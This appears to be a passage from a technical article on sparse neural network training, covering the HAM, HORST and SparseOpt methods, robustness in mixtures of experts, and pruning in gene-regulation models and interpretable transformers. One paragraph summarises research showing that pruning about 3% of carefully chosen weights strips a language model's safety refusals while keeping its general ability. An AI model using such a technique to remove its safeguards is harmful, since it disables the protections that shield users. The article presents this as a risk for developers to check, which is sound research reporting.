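The product doubles the number of trained parameters and slows down near zero when the inner scale is small, while Sign-In's resets disturb training. HAM, an optimizer (a rule for updating weights) proposed by Jacobs, Gadhikar and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Aware Minimization*, imitates the product's effect without using two factors. It first takes an ordinary training step, which gives a weight θ′, and then rescales the result:

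new weight = θ′ · exp(−η · (α · sign(θ′) · g + λ))

Here η is the learning rate, g the gradient, α the strength of the effect and λ a small extra shrinkage. If η is 0.1, α is 200, g is 0.001 and λ is zero, the ordinary step lowers each weight by 0.0001, and the rescaling then shrinks positive weights by about 2%. A weight of 0.5 falls to about 0.49, mostly through the rescaling. A weight of 0.001 falls to about 0.00088, mostly through the ordinary step, which can also carry it across zero. In the limit of small steps, a weight moves 1 + α|θ| times as fast as in ordinary training, so near zero it still moves at about the ordinary speed.

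A larger α shifts HAM's implicit bias from L2 toward L1. A strong L1 bias would require a very small learning rate, so Jacobs and colleagues recommend combining HAM with a pruning method. On ImageNet at 90% sparsity, HAM raised accuracy with a random mask from 71.56% to 72.72%, about twice the gain from Sign-In. It also raised AC/DC's accuracy from 74.75% to 76.66%, close to the 76.72% of an ordinary dense network. The gap between the random mask and AC/DC therefore widened from 3.19 to 3.94 points. HAM is a better optimizer in general, including for dense networks, but it does not remove the disadvantage of starting sparse.

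HAM helps less with transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Transformers usually train with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so all weights move by similar amounts. This keeps training stable but favors solutions in which many weights have similar sizes, the opposite of what pruning needs. HAM rescales using the raw gradient, which does not match AdamW's steps.

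In *HORST*, Jacobs, Jain and Burkholz (2026) introduce a method of the same name that instead puts AdamW's normalized gradient into the exponential. The rescaling has to come after the normalization because, in a simplified version of AdamW that uses only the gradient's sign, multiplying the gradient by a positive factor first changes nothing. They prove that this order gives an L1 bias for a family of related methods on linear classification problems, but the limiting case closest to AdamW remains unproved.

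They tested HORST on DeiT, a transformer for images, with AC/DC as the pruning method. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Model | Optimizer | 70% sparsity | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-base | AdamW | 76.15% | 74.18% | 68.86% |
| DeiT-base | HORST | 78.89% | 78.63% | 76.83% |
| DeiT-small | AdamW | 71.59% | 67.07% | 59.64% |
| DeiT-small | HORST | 78.42% | 75.83% | 69.41% |

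HORST's gains are far larger than those of Sign-In. In a single run of DeiT-small at 90% sparsity, HORST reached 70.5%, HAM 60.06%, and AdamW 59.23%. At 70% sparsity, HORST still led by 5.2 points after 600 epochs of training instead of 300, again in a single run. However, the researchers tried several values for HORST's extra settings and used default settings for AdamW, which may have favored HORST.

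They also trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 124 million parameters, and then deleted the smallest weights in most of its layers without retraining. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Before pruning, it was 23.5 with AdamW and 23.6 with HORST. At 50% sparsity, it rose to 237 with AdamW, 106 with HAM and 70 with HORST. HORST's model tolerated pruning much better than the others, but it still predicted text much worse than before.

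AC/DC has dense phases and the GPT-2 models trained densely throughout, so these experiments do not test transformers that are sparse from the start. In a small test of that kind, using a random mask at 50% sparsity, Sign-In raised DeiT-small's accuracy from 69.31% to 70.62%.

### A distortion from batch normalization

Even with good signs, a standard component of image networks can hinder sparse training. Batch normalization takes each neuron's summed input and divides it by its typical spread over a batch of examples. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *SparseOpt*, calculated what happens when a neuron loses a share s of its inputs. The spread of a sum of independent terms grows with the square root of their number, so the sparse neuron's spread is √(1−s) times that of a dense one. Dividing by this smaller number enlarges its gradient by

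1/√(1−s)

At 90% sparsity the factor is 3.2. Sparsity usually varies between neurons, and a neuron at 50% sparsity has a factor of 1.4 while one at 99% has a factor of 10. These differences change the direction of the training step as well as its length. If every neuron were equally sparse, the effect would resemble a higher learning rate. In dynamic sparse training, the factors also jump whenever the mask changes.

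SparseOpt multiplies each neuron's gradient by √(1−s) to cancel the distortion, then rescales all gradients together to keep the overall step size about the same. The calculation assumes independent weights and inputs that average zero. Training may not preserve these conditions, but measurements in a small network agreed with the formula. The table shows how SparseOpt affects RigL when training ResNet50 on ImageNet.

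| Sparsity | Optimizer | 90 epochs | 180 epochs | 270 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Standard | 73.88% | 74.99% | 75.26% |
| 90% | SparseOpt | 74.41% | 75.06% | 75.26% |
| 97% | Standard | 69.94% | 72.00% | 72.35% |
| 97% | SparseOpt | 71.15% | 72.65% | 72.66% |

The correction mostly speeds up training. At 97% sparsity it adds 1.21 points after 90 epochs but only 0.31 after 270, and at 90% sparsity its benefit disappears with long training. With SET, a method that adds connections at random, the corrected network at 90% sparsity scored 74.85% after 270 epochs, compared with 75.17% for the standard one.

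SparseOpt came mainly from the University of Calgary, where Mohammed Adnan derived and implemented the method. According to the paper's contribution statement, Burkholz was one of three senior authors who gave feedback on the method and the writing.

### What the zeros save

Higher accuracy at a given sparsity does not by itself reduce the time or compute that training takes. Dynamic sparse training can need up to five times as many epochs as dense training to reach the same accuracy. Adnan and colleagues conclude that existing methods save little or no total training time in practice.

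Sign-In trains each weight as a product of two factors. This doubles the number of trained parameters, so a 90% sparse network trains a fifth as many as the dense one instead of a tenth. Gadhikar and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that this adds about 5% to the training time of ResNet50, with little extra memory unless batches are small. After training, each pair of factors merges into one weight, so the finished model is no larger. HAM and HORST avoid the doubling.

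Scattered zeros save time only if the hardware and software can skip them. The example code for Sign-In stores full-size arrays, sets the masked entries to zero and runs an ordinary dense calculation, which is suitable for measuring accuracy but saves no multiplications. Graphics processors gain more from structured sparsity, which removes whole neurons or regular groups of weights. Jacobs and Burkholz note that their theory of the product does not apply to masks for whole neurons, and that scattered zeros generally allow higher sparsity at the same accuracy.

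## Whether sparse networks are more robust and trustworthy

A sparse network that saves little training time could still be worth having if it were more reliable. Such a network is usually called "trustworthy", a term that covers at least five properties. A model resists random noise if accidental disturbances, such as grain in a photograph, rarely change its answer. It resists attack if disturbances chosen by an adversary rarely change its answer either. It is interpretable if people can work out how it reaches its answers, fair if its errors do not fall mainly on particular groups, and private if nobody can use it to recover personal details from its training data.

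Showing that a model has one of these properties doesn't show that it has another. A model may work well on images with random specks and still fail when an attacker changes a few well-chosen pixels. This is why Burkholz cautioned, as Michely reported in 2023, that one model might not combine all the advantages of compression.

"Sparse" also has two meanings here. The previous sections dealt with weight sparsity, in which most weights are zero for every input. In activation sparsity, the network keeps its weights but uses only some of them for each input. A mixture of experts with eight subnetworks of a million weights each may use two subnetworks at a time, but it must still store all eight million weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies such models as dense in their weights.

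### How a mixture of experts can filter noise

SPARSE-ML's most direct study of robustness concerns activation sparsity. Sun and colleagues, who acknowledge the grant's funding, compare a mixture of experts with a dense model that has the same total number of weights, so size alone cannot explain any difference between them.

Their theory uses a simple linear model. Each input belongs to one of several types, and its signal is zero outside the block of numbers reserved for that type. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the numbers in that block, but the model receives the input only after random noise has disturbed every number, including the zeros. This feature noise stands in for the messy internal signals of a large network.

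The dense model also has separate weights for each block, but it uses all of them on every input, so it picks up noise from blocks that contain no signal. In the mixture, a router passes only the relevant block to the matching expert. Without noise, both models could be perfect. With noise, and with one number per block, the lowest errors they can reach are

sparse error = Σ pᵢ · σ²βᵢ²vᵢ / (vᵢ + σ²)

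dense error = Σ pᵢ · σ²βᵢ²vᵢ / (pᵢvᵢ + σ²)

Here pᵢ is the probability of type i, vᵢ the variance of its signal, βᵢ its true weight and σ² the variance of the noise. The formulas differ only in the pᵢ in the second denominator. Since pᵢ is at most 1, the dense error is never the smaller of the two.

Suppose there are two equally likely experts, and the signal variance, noise variance and true weights are all 1. The sparse error is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50 and the dense error is 1/(0.5 + 1) = 0.67. The best weight for an expert is 1/2 instead of the true weight 1, because a smaller weight lets through less noise. The best weight for the dense model is only 1/3, because each of its weights receives only noise half the time. With ten equally likely experts, the dense error rises to 0.91 while the sparse error stays at 0.50.

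The sparse model can lose its advantage if the noise is much stronger in use than in training. In the two-expert example, the models do equally badly when the noise variance reaches 7, and above that the dense model does better because its weights are smaller. This doesn't happen if the signal is strong enough. With k equally likely experts, the formulas imply that the sparse model does better at every noise level above the one in training if the signal variance is at least √k times the training noise variance. Sun and colleagues say a factor of four is enough, which holds for up to 16 such experts.

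All of this assumes that the router chooses correctly. Sun and colleagues prove that a simple classifier can learn to route almost perfectly if the data have the block structure and enough examples are labeled with the right expert. But a disturbance can make the router choose the wrong expert. Suppose this happens in the two-expert example because a false signal, twice the usual size, appears in the other block. The chosen expert ignores the real signal, so the sparse model's error rises to 2.25, compared with 1.11 for the dense model. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a dense model may cope better in such cases. An attacker could try to cause this failure, so the result for random noise does not apply to attacks.

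### Tests of the noise filter

On artificial data with a perfect block structure, the sparse model classified 70.3% of noisy examples correctly and the dense one 60.6%. When the researchers blurred the blocks into one another, both became less accurate, but the gap stayed between 9 and 10 percentage points. They gave the sparse model the correct expert for each example, so this test leaves out routing errors.

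They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a finished model's internal signals, on the small language model T5-small. The table shows how many points each probe lost when strong random noise disturbed those signals.

| Task | Lasso | Ridge | Elastic net | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 10.78 | 12.27 | 10.55 | 8.60 |
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 10.25 | 12.39 | 12.19 | 7.67 |
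| Logical relation of sentences (MNLI) | 11.61 | 10.45 | 9.31 | 7.98 |
| News topic (AG News) | 5.19 | 5.98 | 3.92 | 7.75 |

The mixture lost the least on three tasks and the most on AG News. An appendix table for the same noise level reverses the AG News result: the mixtures lost about 26 to 27 points and Lasso lost 32. The two tables also give different losses for Lasso on the other tasks, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

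The probes allow a small comparison of the two kinds of sparsity. Lasso's L1 penalty sets many weights to zero, and ridge's L2 penalty does not. Lasso lost less than ridge on three of the four tasks, by at most 2.1 points.

Sun and colleagues compared two image transformers on images with random pixel noise from ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with artificially damaged photographs.

| Noise level | Dense model (ViT-L/16) | Mixture of experts (V-MoE-B/16) |
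|---|---|---|
| None | 84.33% | 84.82% |
| 1 | 80.65% | 82.35% |
| 3 | 74.19% | 77.91% |
| 5 (highest) | 46.57% | 59.65% |

The two models are nearly equally accurate on clean images, but the mixture then pulls ahead by 13 points. This fits the theory, but the models differ in more than their routing. The mixture received images of 384 by 384 pixels and the dense model images of 224 by 224, so the mixture had almost three times as many pixels. The training recipes also differed. Sun and colleagues conclude that higher total capacity does not explain the result, because the mixture activates only 114 million weights per input, against 307 million for the dense model. The number of active weights cannot establish this, because a mixture's total capacity also includes its idle experts. A fair test would match the resolution, training and total size of the two models.

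In another experiment, the researchers divided parts of an existing language model, T5-base, into 96 experts. When they swapped words or added typing errors in the sentiment task, the model with 40 experts active lost less accuracy than the full model and was more accurate on the altered text. This is better evidence that selective activation can help than a comparison of unrelated models, but it covers only one task.

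### Removed weights and damaged images

The closest evidence on weight sparsity comes from outside the project. In *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) took networks whose masks change during training and tested them on images with noise, blur, bad weather and other damage. In one experiment, a ResNet34 with half its weights removed handled 18 of 19 kinds of damage better than its dense counterpart.

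The average gains were mostly small. The table gives accuracy on damaged data for the dense network and the best of three dynamic sparse methods.

| Data and network | Sparsity | Dense | Best sparse method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, VGG16 | 40% | 73.32% | 73.64% |
| CIFAR-100-C, ResNet34 | 40% | 51.65% | 52.56% |
| ImageNet-C, ResNet50 | 10% | 38.38% | 38.72% |
| ImageNet-C, DeiT-base | 10% | 54.68% | 55.15% |
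| Damaged video clips, I3D | 10% | 53.58% | 56.30% |

The benefit was largest for severe noise. Under the strongest Gaussian and impulse noise on ImageNet-C, one method improved on the dense network's accuracy by nearly 25% in relative terms. Wu and colleagues suggest that sparse networks rely less on fine detail, which this kind of noise damages most. To test the idea, they removed fine detail from the test images, and the sparse networks lost less accuracy than the dense ones. Removing coarse structure reduced the accuracy of both about equally.

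These networks kept between 50% and 90% of their weights, whereas SPARSE-ML's training methods aim for networks that keep 10% or less. Wu and colleagues' experiments support mild sparsity as a form of regularization but do not show that very sparse networks are robust, a question they leave to future work.

### Attacks, unequal errors and privacy

In theory, removing many weights can make a network easier to attack. Attackers exploit sharp changes in a network's output caused by small changes in its input. The lower bound in *No Free Prune* implies that these sharp changes are unavoidable when a network with few effective parameters closely fits noisy examples. However, the bound does not apply to networks that do not fit the noise, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which dynamic sparse training improved performance on adversarial examples. The effect of weight sparsity on attacks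 therefore depends on how the network is trained and what it has memorized.

Pruning can also sharply increase errors on a small set of examples while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged, as Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) found in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*. The added errors disproportionately affected examples with features that were rare in the training data, which are often features of underrepresented groups of people. The ImageNet accuracies of methods such as Sign-In, HAM and HORST are averages over all test images, so they cannot show whether these methods have the same problem.

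Something similar can happen to a language model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that matter for refusals but not for general ability. Removing about 3% of the model's weights, chosen this way, compromised its safety but largely preserved its usefulness. Ordinary pruning doesn't target these weights, so it need not have the same effect. But a developer who checks only general ability after pruning could miss a loss of safety.

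CISPA lists a 2026 workshop paper on privacy by Burkholz's group, *Prune to Protect*. It is about pruning training data, so it does not show whether removing weights protects privacy. The group's other 2026 security work is about networks of AI agents rather than sparse weights.

### Gene regulation: sparse, accurate and biologically wrong

Burkholz chose biomedicine as her testing ground. The main work there so far is *Pruning neural network models for gene regulatory dynamics* (Hossain, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote. It is about the proteins that switch genes on and off. Each gene responds to only a few of these proteins, so a realistic model should be sparse.

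The researchers started from PHOENIX, a neural network that predicts how fast the activity of each gene is changing and adds up these changes over time. They pruned it with a method called DASH, which combines what the network has learned with what biologists already know. For a network with one layer, each link receives the score

score = (1 − λ) · |learned weight| + λ · |prior knowledge|

where the learned weights are first put on a common scale. DASH repeatedly trains the network and deletes the links with the lowest scores. Suppose λ is 0.75. A link with a learned weight of 0.8 but no biological support scores 0.2, while a link with a weight of 0.3 and full support (a value of 1) scores 0.825, so DASH deletes the first one sooner. PHOENIX has two layers, and DASH scores them so that the combined path from a protein to a gene reflects the prior knowledge.

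That knowledge comes from databases that record which proteins interact with one another and whether the DNA next to a gene contains a pattern that a given protein can bind to. Hossain and colleagues checked the finished models against separate experiments that had measured where the proteins actually bind. They also simulated a system of 350 genes in which they knew every link. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of real links that a model finds and the share of absent links that it leaves out. Random guessing scores 50%.

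| Method | Basis for pruning | Simulation | Breast cancer | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (PHOENIX) | – | 51.8% | 49.99% | 49.87% |
| Iterative magnitude pruning | Data | 61.7% | 50.34% | 49.99% |
| SparseFlow | Data | 70.9% | 49.70% | 49.89% |
| BioPrune | Prior knowledge | 87.3% | 95.67% | 79.23% |
| DASH | Both | 90.7% | 95.69% | 88.43% |

On the breast cancer data from 198 patients, SparseFlow removed 95.7% of the weights and predicted gene activity as accurately as DASH. But its links matched the real ones no better than chance, so a sparse and accurate model can still misrepresent the biology.

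Most of the difference came from prior knowledge. For breast cancer, BioPrune, which ignores the learned weights when pruning, did as well as DASH. The data contributed more in yeast, where DASH beat BioPrune by 9 points. DASH led by only about 2 points on a second yeast reference, which was based on experiments that altered the regulating proteins.

In this study, an "interpretable" model is one whose links agree with known interactions between genes. This definition is useful to a biologist looking for drug targets, but it favors models that confirm what databases already contain. Hossain and colleagues warn that wrong prior knowledge could lead DASH to a wrong model, and they recommend the method mainly for sciences with long-tested knowledge.

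### Readable circuits and their price

There is no comparable list of correct links for language models. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead measured interpretability by circuit size, where a circuit is the smallest part of a network that can perform a given task. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand.

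The researchers then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without losing the ability to do it, and what remained was the circuit for that task. The circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine links. One neuron detects an opening mark, another registers its type, and a later part of the network copies the type to the end of the text. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task, which is good evidence that the model uses it.

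Understanding a model does not make it robust. A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute this average, and used long lists to make the model close nested lists incorrectly. Sparsity helped them find this weakness but did not remove it, and the same trick worked on dense models of similar ability.

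*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights rather than circuits. Its experiments found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these transformers one at a time, far more than in dense models.

The sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained are easier to read, but they estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. SPARSE-ML's aim is to reduce computation. Gao and colleagues also start training from a dense network and gradually remove weights, so their method does not solve SPARSE-ML's problem of training a small network from scratch. They have not kept models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and in harder tasks some neurons still serve several purposes.
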